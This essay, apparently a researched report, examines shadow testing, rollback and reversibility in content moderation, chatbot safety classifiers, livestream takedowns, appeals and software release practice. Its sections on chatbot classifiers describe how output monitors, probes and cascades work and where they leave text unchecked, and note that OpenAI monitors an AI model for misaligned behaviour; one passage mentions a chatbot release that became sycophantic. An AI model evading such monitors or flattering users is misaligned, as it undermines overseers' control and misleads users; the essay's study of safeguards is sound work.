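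DoorDash tested an image filter this way for two weeks. It sent every image to an outside service, took no action on the results, and had people review the flagged images and a sample of the others. The service flagged so many harmless images that DoorDash rejected it. At the rate of 200,000 images a day that Pereira gives in the talk, the test would have covered about 2.8 million images without wrongly blocking any. DoorDash introduced its voice filter similarly. It first ran the filter on all calls while people reviewed what it flagged, and later let the filter end calls.

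On Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, six users could remove a post as spam by flagging it. As an intermediate step after a successful shadow test, the company let its spam detector cast some of those flags, first one per post and then three, according to Yan (2023), in *Content Moderation & Fraud Detection*. At least three people still had to flag the post, so the detector could speed up a removal but couldn't remove anything by itself.

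These methods were already common by 2023. Winder, Marsden and Rotundo interviewed platforms and their suppliers for the UK communications regulator Ofcom, and reported in *Automated Content Classification (ACC) Systems* (2023) that companies often ran new models in shadow mode, tried them on a small share of traffic and rolled them back if problems appeared, sometimes automatically. The largest platforms deployed about a thousand new models a day, so these safeguards evidently don't prevent frequent releases. More recently, Pereira's *After It Works* described how DoorDash uses shadow mode when it changes a model or the instructions given to an LLM. DoorDash also uses backtesting, running the new version on stored messages, which is faster because engineers don't have to wait for new ones.

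### What a silent test leaves out

A shadow test can't show how people change their behaviour when a filter acts, because in shadow mode it doesn't act. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (Kaushik, Brown and colleagues, 2026) found that users whose messages had been filtered altered their wording to get past the filter. Other users comply, and when Roblox experimented with warnings and time-outs in text chat, the number of filtered messages fell by 5%. A filter that looks excellent in a shadow test may therefore get worse within days of release, or may reduce abuse by more than the amount it blocks.

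The platforms that Winder and colleagues interviewed named changes in users' behaviour as the most common cause of model failure. Rolling back to an older model can therefore work poorly, for the same reason that a trading firm may not want last month's model. *Bandits for Online Calibration* describes how Meta responded to changing violations by continually adjusting the weight it gave each of its models. This raised its main measure of effectiveness by 13%.

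Platforms also learn late, or never, whether a decision was correct. DoorDash often learns that it delivered an abusive message only when someone complains. People rarely complain about mild abuse, so DoorDash's first training data contained very bad messages and perfectly good ones, with little in between. Platforms may have deleted an item by the time they want to review it, or the law may forbid them to keep it.

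User reports are also biased in a shadow test. If the live filter blocks a message that the new version would have allowed, nobody receives it, so nobody can report it. User reports will therefore tend to favour the new version where it is more lenient, unless reviewers also judge the blocked messages.

Rare harms are even harder to measure. In a filing to California, Roblox reported flagging 15.2 million of 282 billion items, about one in 18,500. Suppose harmful items are that rare and a filter misses a tenth of them. Then one item in 185,000 is harmful and missed, and by the 3/*r* rule, reviewers would have to read about 555,000 randomly chosen items for a 95% chance of finding one. At ten seconds each, that would take over 1,500 hours. Pereira found that reviewers stopped paying proper attention if DoorDash gave them many more than a thousand examples.

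Reviewing only the disagreements makes the review far more manageable, but it can't reveal harmful messages that both versions miss. Even for more common problems, when Instagram's engineers labelled samples by hand to compare experiments, the error ranges were so wide that they often couldn't tell which version was better. They eventually used the hand labels to work out how often a given classifier score meant a real violation, then applied the classifier to everything in the experiment.

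### Stopping a chatbot partway through an answer

A chatbot writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually displays each token as it goes. The operator therefore has to decide how much text to hold back while a classifier checks it.

A service can delete text that has already appeared on the screen, but the user may have read or copied it, and a program that received it may have acted on it. Stopping an answer halfway still keeps the rest from appearing, which may include the most harmful content.

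Holding back the whole answer until it has been checked is the safest option and the slowest. Suppose a chatbot writes 50 tokens a second and an answer has 500 tokens. If the service checks only the finished answer, the user sees nothing for ten seconds. If it checks each 25-token sentence and a check takes a tenth of a second, the first sentence appears after 0.6 seconds. The last appears only a tenth of a second later than it would without checks, because the classifier checks each sentence while the chatbot writes the next. *SentGuard* (2026) proposes checking sentence by sentence, and argues that single tokens carry too little meaning for steady decisions.

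Checking every token avoids the initial wait if the classifier keeps up. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a classifier that labels each token as the chatbot produces it. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) tests whether such a classifier is fast enough by dividing its time per decision by the chatbot's time per token. If the result is below 1, the verdict arrives in time to stop the next token. At 50 tokens a second, the chatbot takes 20 milliseconds per token, so a classifier that needs 15 milliseconds keeps up. After ten seconds, one that needs 30 milliseconds would have checked only 333 of the 500 tokens. If the service showed every token immediately, the user would have seen 167 unchecked tokens.

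A fast classifier still can't check text the chatbot hasn't written yet. The beginning of an answer can seem harmless until later text makes it harmful, and by then the user has already received it. A longer buffer helps but makes the user wait longer.

### Computing costs and refused requests

Anthropic's first classifiers for its chatbot Claude increased computing use by 23.7% and the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the newer system increases computing use by about 1%.

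In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first built a cascade in which the first model used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. Together, the two models used 1/3 + 1/10, or 43%, of the compute needed to run the second model on everything. The first model accounted for 77% of that because it had to read every conversation.

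They then replaced the cheap model with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that Claude already computes as it writes, so it costs almost nothing to run. Anthropic had found in 2025 that a classifier reusing the chatbot's computation could match a separate one that added about 25% to computing costs.

Anthropic ran the new system in shadow mode on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% of requests. At 10 million requests a day, flagging 0.05% would mean 5,000 refusals a day, some of which might be justified.

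The fall from 0.38% to 0.05% probably overstates the new design's improvement, because Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of production requests. The cascade without the probe refused 0.036%, slightly fewer than the final system. The probe's main contribution was therefore to reduce the computation needed for the checks, to about 3.5% of what the older design used.

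Google DeepMind has used probes on its chatbot Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested a system in which a probe decided the clearly harmful and clearly harmless cases and an LLM decided the rest. The system used the LLM for less than 10% of requests and cost about a fiftieth as much as using it for all of them. It also missed fewer harmful requests than the LLM alone, although the margins of error were wide. A cascade can thus be more accurate than its expensive model if the cheap one is right about cases that the expensive one gets wrong. The probes examined only the user's request, which avoids having to withdraw text but can't catch a harmful answer to a request that looked innocent.

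Some laboratories' checks take more computing power. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, reports that OpenAI monitors all tool use by its Astra model outside the company for signs of misaligned behaviour, and that OpenAI says this takes significant computing power. On GPT-5's thinking models, OpenAI checks for biological misuse in two stages. A fast classifier identifies the topic, and a reasoning model then determines whether the user may see the response.

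A low average refusal rate can also hide a high one for a few users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's first classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the questions in a general chemistry test but 26.05% in a much more specialised one. A chemist who asked 20 of the specialised questions would have had about five refused. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes. A canary release to 1% of users might include very few chemists, so engineers would need to test specialist questions separately to notice the problem.

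## Live video, wrongful removals and restoring posts

A platform that leaves a violent video up too long can't recall the copies people have saved. That is a reason to remove doubtful posts at once and restore any that were removed by mistake, but a restored post may be worth much less than one that never came down.

Suppose a news post gets half of its readers in the first six hours, half of the remainder in the next six, and so on. If a filter removes the post immediately and the platform restores it a day later, the post loses about 94% of its readers. A video about fixing a tap, whose daily views halve every year, would lose about 0.2% of its viewers.

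### The Christchurch video

On 15 March 2019, a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack live on Facebook for 17 minutes, according to The Independent's *New Zealand attack*. *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, by Facebook vice-president Rosen, is the company's fullest account. It reports that the stream had fewer than 200 views while it was live, and that no one reported it until 12 minutes after it ended. Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the police, and by then it had about 4,000 views.

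Before Facebook knew about the video, someone had posted a link to a copy on the message board 8chan. In the first 24 hours, Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 others after they had appeared. It therefore stopped about 80% of the copies it knew of before anyone could watch them on Facebook. The true share was probably lower, since these figures leave out any copies Facebook missed.

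Sonderby (2019) explained in *Update on New Zealand* that Facebook had hashed the original video, storing a digital fingerprint that also matches similar-looking videos. But people filmed the video off televisions or recorded their screens, and some edited it to defeat the matching. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions and started matching the soundtrack as well.

Facebook's classifier had missed the original stream. Rosen said a classifier needs many thousands of examples to learn from, and attacks like this one are rare. A more sensitive classifier might have flagged thousands of harmless video game streams, and reviewers could then have overlooked the real attack. Facebook's 15,000 or so reviewers could have handled the extra work. If the classifier had flagged 5,000 streams a day and each took 30 seconds to check, the checks would have taken about 42 hours a day in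 total. Keeping reviewers attentive when almost every alarm was false, and having someone look at each one within a minute or two, would have been harder.

Facebook's handling of reports also slowed its response. It moved reports about live video to the front of the queue, but did the same for video that had just ended only if the viewer chose "suicide" as the reason. The first person to report the attack did so after the video had ended and chose a different reason, so the report was not prioritized.

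Some people suggested a broadcast delay like those used in television. Rosen replied that there were millions of live broadcasts a day and that a delay would slow viewers' reports. If only viewers are looking for violence, a ten-minute delay only makes their reports ten minutes later. A delay helps only if a classifier or a reviewer sees the video first, and in 2019 Facebook had no classifier that could recognise this attack.

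### An attack stream cut within two minutes

The streaming service Twitch reacted much faster on 14 May 2022, when a gunman killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. He streamed for 24 minutes, mostly while driving to the supermarket. The Root reported that Twitch ended the stream about two minutes after he shot the first person. Fewer than 30 people had watched any of it, but copies still spread, according to BuzzFeed News.

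Stopping a stream early reduces the chance that someone copies it, and one copy is enough for the video to be reposted. If each viewer has a 1% chance of saving the video, the chance that at least one does is about 25% with 28 viewers and 87% with 200. But people who come to watch an attack may be far more likely to save it than ordinary viewers.

Next TV's *N.Y. Governor, Attorney General Seek New Social Media Restrictions* reports that the two officials later called for a form of "tape delay" on live streams. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, argued in *In wake of Buffalo shooting, New York AG's livestreaming policy recommendations* that the proposals threatened First Amendment rights. A two-minute delay might have kept the Buffalo shooting off the air if Twitch could have detected it without viewers' help. It would also have put a two-minute gap between viewers' questions and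 streamers' answers, and many streamers broadcast live so that they can talk with viewers.

### Removing too much at once

In March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Facebook's spam filter began removing links to ordinary news stories, including some about school closures. Rosen blamed an automated system meant to remove links to abusive websites, according to the South China Morning Post's *Facebook says bug in anti-spam system mistook legitimate news stories* (2020). PBS's *Facebook bug wrongly deleted authentic coronavirus news* (2020) reports that Facebook restored all the posts the day it acknowledged the fault.

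This reversal went about as well as a reversal can. Facebook still had the posts, and it could restore them in bulk because the same fault had removed them all. But a post restored in the evening didn't help a parent who had needed to know that morning whether a school was open.

YouTube's mistakes that spring were harder to reverse because they had no single cause. The pandemic kept many of its reviewers at home, and YouTube chose to rely more on software and remove too much rather than leave more harmful videos up. It removed 11.4 million videos in the second quarter of 2020 (Axios, *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation*, 2020), a record for a single quarter (YouTube, *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19*, 2020). Removals for violent extremism alone rose from about 260,000 to 921,000 (TheWrap, *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift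 Away From Human Moderators*).

Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* reports that appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000 and reinstated videos from 41,000 to 161,000, so the success rate of appeals rose from about 25% to about 50%. Removals also roughly doubled, so people were about as likely to appeal as before. The software was therefore probably making more mistakes per removal, as YouTube had expected.

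Users appealed only about 3% of removals. If even 5% of the removals they didn't appeal were mistakes, YouTube wrongly kept down about 550,000 videos, more than three times as many as it reinstated. Appeal figures can therefore greatly understate the damage from an overly strict filter.

### Losing an account

Wrongly banning an account can do more harm than wrongly removing a post, because the owner may lose years of photos, contacts and a source of income at once. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, disables billions of accounts a year, many for good reason, McConnell writes in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*. McConnell sits on the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions.

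The Oversight Board examined a ban for the first time in *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026). It agreed with Meta's 2025 decision to ban an Instagram user who had threatened a journalist. But it also received more than 750 eligible public comments, largely from people who did not understand why Meta had banned them or thought the reason was wrong. Many said Meta had accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material when they had posted nothing like it. These complaints can't show how often Meta makes such mistakes, because people with no complaint had little reason to write in.

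*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes several cases first reported by the *New York Times*. Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers, appealed against a ban and lost a week later. Meta told her it would permanently delete her information and she could not ask for another review. Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth group, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. She sent identity documents, complained to a regulator and wrote to Meta's staff, but made no progress until the newspaper intervened.

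Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about, and that its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff. That may well be true, but an appeal needs a reviewer who makes different mistakes from the original reviewer. If a model wrongly bans 1,000 accounts, people who are right 90% of the time would restore 900 of them on appeal, while the same model reviewing the same evidence might restore almost none.

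Meta is moving quickly towards automated review. By June 2026, LLMs had replaced people for about half of review requests, according to the *Financial Times*, cited in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026). The company aimed for at least 90% for some kinds of violation by the end of the year.

### Restrictions during a campaign

On 17 October 2026, supporters of the American protest movement No Kings held events across the country to encourage early voting. At about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time, Meta suspended the movement's Instagram account. *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* (Legum, 2026) reports that the account reappeared about 90 minutes later, but the organisers could not post until after 5 p.m. This was extremely fast by the standards of account appeals, but the organisers still lost most of the afternoon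 they had planned for. Meta first blamed the account's unusually high activity, then said its security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts in bursts.

On 10 October, 15 days before the runoff, President Lula's campaign complained to Brazil's electoral court that Meta was limiting the president's reach. Meta denied favouring either candidate and blamed technical errors. Prosecutors doubted this, because the errors differed between the candidates. Meta listed 17 measures for the court, including a promise that a person would review within two hours any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts.

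A news post that gets half its remaining readers every six hours loses about a fifth of them if it is removed for the first two hours, so the promise of a two-hour human review was worth having. Lula won with 51.8% of the valid vote. If he had narrowly lost, restoring his reach afterwards would not have remedied the harm. Meta can hardly offer everyone a two-hour human review, but it could rank appeals by how quickly the restricted material loses its value. That would help a local shop advertising a weekend sale as well as a president.

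### Meta's higher threshold

In January 2025, Meta decided that its filters should remove fewer harmless posts. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said Meta would require much higher confidence before its filters removed anything, and would use them mainly to find illegal or severe material. Meta would act on lesser violations only after someone reported them. Zuckerberg called this a trade-off because Meta would also "catch less bad stuff", as quoted in Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid In Meta’s New Content Moderation*.

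Suppose a low confidence threshold removes 1,000 posts, of which 200 are harmless, and a high one removes 400, of which 20 are harmless. The high threshold leaves up 180 more harmless posts, but also 420 more harmful ones. It is the better choice only if wrongly removing a post does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as leaving a harmful one up. Restoring posts quickly reduces the harm of wrongful removals, so a platform that does this can use a lower threshold.

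Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) said the company had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%. But a platform that removes less will make fewer wrongful removals even if its filters are no more accurate. Social Media Today accused Meta of leaving up material that its systems could detect and presenting this choice as a success.

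The fairer measure is precision, the percentage of removals that were correct. Meta first published global figures in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), reporting more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram. By the middle of 2026, the figures were about 91% and 92%, according to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), so about one removal in 11 or 12 was still wrong. Since Meta published no global figure from before the change, outsiders can't tell how much of the drop in mistakes came from better decisions. Meta estimates precision by having people check a sample of removals, and it acknowledges in *Precision* (2025) that these people sometimes make mistakes too.

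The number of mistakes can also jump without any change in policy. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug more than doubled wrongful removals for "a very brief period", according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

People also saw more harmful content. At the end of 2024, six or seven of every 10,000 views on Facebook were of violent or graphic content that broke its rules. The number rose to about nine by early 2025, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. It reached 19 or 20 in the third quarter of 2025, fell to 15 or 16 in the fourth, and rose to 20 or 21 in the second quarter of 2026.

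The higher threshold probably caused some of this threefold rise, since Meta partly attributed the increases in the first half of 2025 to its efforts to reduce mistakes. But it attributed the third-quarter increase largely to a change in how reviewers label samples, and the 2026 increase to real-world events. The fall at the end of 2025 followed adjustments to Meta's detection technology, which suggests the filters' settings make a noticeable difference.

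SMEX, a digital rights group, warned that a small reported increase might hide a larger one, because a narrower filter catches less. Meta's method reduces this problem, since it estimates these rates from labelled samples and not from what its filters catch. But Meta said in March 2026 that its next reports would reflect the use of AI tools in this measurement, so the 2026 rates may not be strictly comparable with earlier ones. A change in the rules is harder to allow for, because a post that no longer breaks them drops out of the figures even if it upsets as many people as before. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) points out that Meta changed its hate speech policy worldwide in the same month as the filter change.

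### European duties to preserve and restore

Two EU laws require platforms to make some removals reversible. Under the 2021 regulation on terrorist content online, a national authority can order a platform to remove material within one hour. The platform must then keep the material for six months, out of public view, so that it can restore the post if a complaint or a court challenge succeeds. Investigators can also use the stored copy.

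This combines a fast decision with a slower review, and storing a copy costs little. But the hour starts only when the platform receives the order. In the Christchurch case, the video had spread before Facebook knew about it, so an order would have come too late to contain it.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers a much wider range of decisions, including reducing a post's reach. A platform must give the user reasons and offer a free way to complain, and it can't leave the decision on a complaint to software alone. Hanson ran the business from Portugal, where the act applies. If no person was involved in the appeal, as Constantin's account suggests, Meta's handling of it would be hard to reconcile with that rule. Fines under the act can reach 6% of global revenue, according to RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026).

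Users had appealed 165 million decisions to platforms by February 2026, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). That rate is far higher than the roughly 9% of removals that Meta considers wrong, but people mostly appeal when they think they have a good case.

Users who lose an appeal can go to an independent dispute body. The largest public record of such cases is Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers the year to March 2026. Where the centre could examine a removed post, it disagreed with the platform 52% of the time. Its decisions took 65 days on average. A post removed ten days before an election would come back almost eight weeks after the vote, and might not come back at all, because the centre's decisions are not binding. With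 the same delay, the tap video would lose about 12% of its audience.

The centre accepted more than 5,000 disputes about suspended accounts but received the relevant content and reached a decision in fewer than 150. It overturned about a third of those suspensions. In most of the remaining disputes it decided for the user by default, which did not necessarily restore the account. Some platforms said they could not find the content that had led to the ban. As Waghmare and Sufi argue, restoring something exactly requires a full record of its earlier state. A fair appeal also requires a record of why the platform changed it. The six-month storage rule for terrorist content would be useful for account suspensions too.

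### Actions that are easier to undo

Platforms can often take a less drastic step than removing a post, such as showing it to fewer people, holding it briefly for review or covering it with a warning that readers can click past. If the filter was wrong, the post has lost only part of its audience, and its comments and the links to it still work. In the earlier example, the news post loses half its readers if the platform removes it for its first six hours, but only a quarter if the platform halves its reach for the same period.

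If the filter was right, however, the other readers have seen something harmful. Warnings and reduced reach protect poorly against a video like the one from Christchurch, because anyone who clicks past the warning can save a copy. They work much better for doubtful cases and milder harms. For example, Facebook's spam filter could have put a warning in front of the news links it flagged in March 2020, and parents could still have read about the school closures.

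A compromise between removing a post and fully restoring it can also be the right permanent outcome. In December 2025, a Czech photographer complained about the removal of an artistic nude. Appeals Centre Europe recommended restoring the photo for adults only, and Facebook restored it the following March.

A disadvantage of reducing a post's reach is that the user may not notice. Someone whose post gets 200 readers instead of 1,000 may assume it was dull and not know to appeal, as they would if it had disappeared. This makes the DSA's duty to give reasons especially important for demoted posts. Appeals Centre Europe began accepting disputes about demoted posts and warning screens only in March 2026. Meta has also raised the confidence threshold at which its filters reduce a post's reach, according to FIRE.

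Facebook can suspend users for increasingly long periods, but the Oversight Board found that Instagram has no such penalty. Instagram can stop users from streaming live, and did so ten times to the user who threatened the journalist, but its next serious step is a permanent ban. The board suggested long but temporary suspensions for some severe violations. Freezing a hacked account would also protect other people while its owner proved their identity, without Meta having to delete anything.

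Meta lets users remove the strike for a first minor violation by completing a short lesson on the rule they broke. By August 2025, this had removed more than two million strikes. Nearly half of the users who answered a survey said they hadn't known about the rule they broke.

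## Whether teams that release faster also recover faster

Unlike the companies in these cases, most software teams run ordinary websites and business systems. Surveys of those teams have suggested for more than a decade that the ones that release often also tend to recover quickly. If that is also true for cars, trading and filters, the conflict between speed and reversibility is mostly a sign of poor engineering.

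The best-known surveys come from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), which grew out of research begun in 2013 and joined Google Cloud in 2018. Gene Kim, one of the original researchers, recalls in the foreword to DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) that releases used to take hundreds of manual steps and were so disruptive that teams dared to make them only once a year. The 2013 research found that teams could release several times a day, and that reliability seemed to require smaller, much more frequent releases.

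### What DORA measures

DORA asks how often a team releases and how long a finished change takes to reach users (lead time). It also asks what share of releases cause a failure that needs a rollback, hotfix or other repair (change failure rate), and how long the team generally takes to restore service afterwards (recovery time). A newer measure, the rework rate, is the share of releases that were unplanned and made only to fix a problem users had run into.

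DORA used to group recovery time with the change failure rate as measures of stability. But the change failure rate did not correlate well with the other measures, according to the analyst firm RedMonk (2025). In 2024, DORA moved recovery time into its throughput group, with release frequency and lead time, and added the rework rate to the stability group.

This regrouping is some evidence that teams that release faster also recover faster, because it suggests that people's answers about recovery correlated with their answers about speed. But in DORA's newer results, a team scores as fast partly because it recovers quickly, so comparing throughput with stability can no longer test whether release speed and recovery go together.

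### Why small releases should be easier to reverse

Suppose a team makes 20 changes a month and each has a 2% chance of containing a serious fault. If the team releases all 20 together, the release has a 33% chance of failing. If it fails, engineers have 20 changes to check, and a rollback also withdraws the changes that were fine. If the team releases the changes one at a time, the last change is usually the cause of a failure, and a rollback withdraws only that one.

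A team that releases often has a well-practised release process, so it can use the same process to send out a hotfix. If the process normally takes three weeks, engineers have to skip part of it in an emergency, probably including some of the tests.

The same example shows why the change failure rate can mislead. When the team splits up its releases, its rate falls from 33% to 2%, but its code is no better and still produces an average of 0.4 faults a month. Users do benefit from the quicker recovery.

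### The 2025 results

DORA surveyed 4,867 people in June and July 2025. Only 16% of respondents reported several releases a day, and 55% released once a week or less. About 21% generally recovered from a failed release within an hour, while 43% took at least a day. Tesla withdrew its faulty driving software in less than a day, which was faster than the recovery times reported by that 43%.

DORA sorted respondents into seven groups, based on measures such as throughput, stability and burnout. Two groups, which together made up 40% of respondents, combined good throughput with few failures. DORA concludes that the trade-off between speed and stability "is a myth".

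These groups show that a team can be both fast and stable, but not that a team can speed up without causing more failures. Another 15% of respondents were in a stable group that released more slowly, and 11% were in a group that released regularly but had frequent problems. DORA also cites a third group as a warning against speed without stability, although elsewhere it describes that group as having low throughput.

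### Fast teams may simply be better teams

Suppose a skilled team releases every day and 4% of its releases fail, but only 3% would fail if it released weekly. A weaker team releases monthly and 20% of its releases fail, but 25% would fail if it released weekly. In a survey of these two teams, the faster one would have the lower failure rate. Yet releasing more often raises the failure rate for both teams, and the weaker one would do worse if it copied the stronger one's schedule.

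DORA tries to allow for such differences by comparing respondents with similar traits, working environments and processes, but it can adjust only for what it has measured. In 2025 it stopped describing its results as "effects" and began calling them comparisons, to avoid giving false assurance about causes. It also advises teams to compare an application with its own past results, which is a better test because skill varies less within a team from month to month than it does between companies.

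The answers also depend on what people remember and believe. DORA cites an experiment by the evaluator METR in which AI tools slowed developers down by 19%, although the developers thought the tools had made them 20% more efficient. Survey respondents may also misjudge their typical recovery time. DORA recruited many of them through blogs, emails and social media, which may attract people already interested in its ideas, though it also used a panel to reach groups it would otherwise have missed. Google Cloud also sells services to the software teams that DORA advises.

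### AI-assisted coding

AI coding tools provide a partial test of what happens when teams suddenly produce more changes. In 2024, DORA estimated that each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% more instability, its term for frequent failures and rework. By 2025, 90% of respondents used AI at work. Greater adoption was then associated with higher throughput but still with more instability, and the association with instability seems to have been stronger.

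Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, summarised the result as a gain in throughput that often came with a loss of stability (Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*). He told TechTarget he was not surprised that throughput improved first, because teams are always under pressure to move faster and "stability kind of comes second". On this view, the apparent trade-off is temporary, and teams will become more stable once their testing and release systems catch up.

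DORA checked whether instability did less harm where AI adoption was higher and found no sign of it. Instability was still associated with worse products and more burnout. This is only a survey result, but it counts against the idea that teams can make up for more failures just by using AI to release repairs faster.

DORA also asked how often people used version control, the system that records changes to code, to undo a change. AI adoption was more strongly associated with good team performance among people who did this more often. Undoing a change this way differs from a rollback because the change may not have reached users yet. DORA found that undoing changes more often did not directly reduce instability, and suspects that it helps because AI produces large batches of code that are hard to review.

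In teams that worked in small batches, AI adoption was associated with better products and less frustration, but with slightly smaller gains in how effective individuals felt. DORA attributes the smaller gains to people feeling productive when AI writes a lot of code at once. That would give developers a reason to prefer large changes, which are harder to reverse.

These results may already be out of date, because 61% of respondents in 2025 had never let an AI agent work with little supervision. DORA published a report on AI's return on investment in May 2026. According to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), the report describes a dip in productivity over the first one to three months before output rises. But Harvey's 2026 London conference talk, *AI is an Amplifier*, still relied on the 2025 survey.

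More recent evidence comes from CircleCI, which automatically builds and tests other companies' code. It analysed more than 22 million runs of its service from August 2026, so its figures don't depend on anyone's memory. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) reported that developers were repairing broken main branches (the shared copy of a team's code) sooner than at the start of the year, but that most teams were not shipping any faster. Repairs can therefore get faster without releases getting faster, at least over a few months. However, CircleCI measured repairs to code before release, which are easier than repairs to a service people are using.

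### Automated releases at large operators

Large operators show that frequent releases are technically possible. Kim writes that Amazon made 136,000 releases a day in 2015, or about one every 0.6 seconds. At that rate, most releases must have received very little human attention. Amazon could release this often because it had divided its software into thousands of small services, which teams could change and release independently. The total covers releases across all of these services.

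A high release count also doesn't show how many faults the automated checks caught. Uber reports that faults on its machine-learning platform now surface within hours, but it doesn't report how many the checks miss.

Spotify's experience suggests that teams that release faster also need to reverse changes faster. AI more than doubled the number of code changes Spotify's engineers merged each month, and the company responded by changing its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026).

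Suppose a company goes from 1,000 releases a month to 2,000 and 5% still fail, so failures rise from 50 a month to 100. If each takes half an hour to reverse, the total time spent with a failed release in place rises from 25 hours to 50. To get back to 25, the company has to recover in 15 minutes or halve its failure rate. A company that releases faster without improving its rollback system will therefore provide worse service, even if each release is as safe as before.

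### Machine-learning services

The argument for small releases assumes that a fault shows up soon after the release that caused it. According to *ML Operations*, a textbook chapter, ordinary software tends to fail with an error message, while machine-learning systems can get gradually worse without raising any alarm. For example, a model that predicts taxi demand may become less accurate because people's habits have changed. No release caused the problem, so the change failure rate doesn't include it, and a rollback wouldn't fix it.

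A small change to a model can also be hard to inspect. An engineer can read ten altered lines of code, but retraining a model on one more day of data may slightly alter millions of numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them which customers will get a different answer.

Good monitoring helps, but answer quality is difficult to monitor. Murphy and Underwood say Microsoft's Azure checks new models in its user interface by having other language models judge the answers and by counting employees' "thumbs up" clicks. They think this catches outrageous answers but gives no clear measure of quality. They also point to an OpenAI release that made a chatbot "overly supportive, but disingenuous". Short-term user feedback on that behaviour had been positive, so a canary release judged by the same feedback might have looked like a success.

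Rollback also requires knowing exactly what the old version was. Murphy and Underwood argue that for a language model, this means recording the training data, any later training, the filters and the standing instructions. Companies that use someone else's model often can't do this. The provider can change the model without changing its name, and a customer who preferred the earlier version has no copy to restore.

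### Cars and trading firms

More than half of DORA's respondents said that losing their main application would affect their organisation a great deal. But fewer than 1% described themselves mainly as developers of embedded software, which runs inside devices such as cars, so the survey provides almost no direct evidence about vehicles.

Rare faults weaken the case for frequent releases. Suppose a company has 3,000 robotaxis and a new fault appears once in 10,000 vehicle-days. By the 3/*r* rule, the company needs ten days for a 95% chance of seeing it. If it releases one change to the whole fleet every day, ten versions may have gone out by then, and any of the ten changes could have caused the fault, not just the latest. This is still better than releasing 30 changes together once a month, but rolling back far enough to remove the fault could mean withdrawing nine good changes. Cloudflare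 had the same difficulty with its feature file, on a much shorter timescale.

Each release of driving software may also need supervised driving and a safety review that automation can't fully replace. If these cost $500,000 per release, monthly releases would cost $6 million a year and daily ones about $183 million. An ordinary web team might spend a few dollars on automated tests for each release, so it has far less reason to combine changes into fewer releases.

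DORA asks how long teams take to restore service, which is a reasonable measure of harm when users just have to wait for a website to come back. The main problem for trading firms is that they have to keep the trades they made in the meantime, so recovery time is a poor measure of the harm. Knight Capital sent faulty orders for about 45 minutes, which would put it among the fastest 21% of respondents, and lost more than $460 million. Waymo took eight weeks to correct its school bus fault on every car, which would put it among the slowest 6%, and reported no collisions.

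A small software change can still cause a trading firm large losses. Changing one number in an algorithm could make it buy a hundred times too many shares, so capping the firm's orders protects it more than capping the size of each release. Each substantially new version also needs a trial under tight limits, and a firm that released one every day would replace each version before its trial was finished.

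Both kinds of company can still benefit from making small changes before release. A robotaxi company could add one change at a time to its test version, replay recorded drives every night, and release to the public once a month. If the test version started driving past stopped school buses, engineers would have only one day's changes to examine, and no car on the road would need a rollback.
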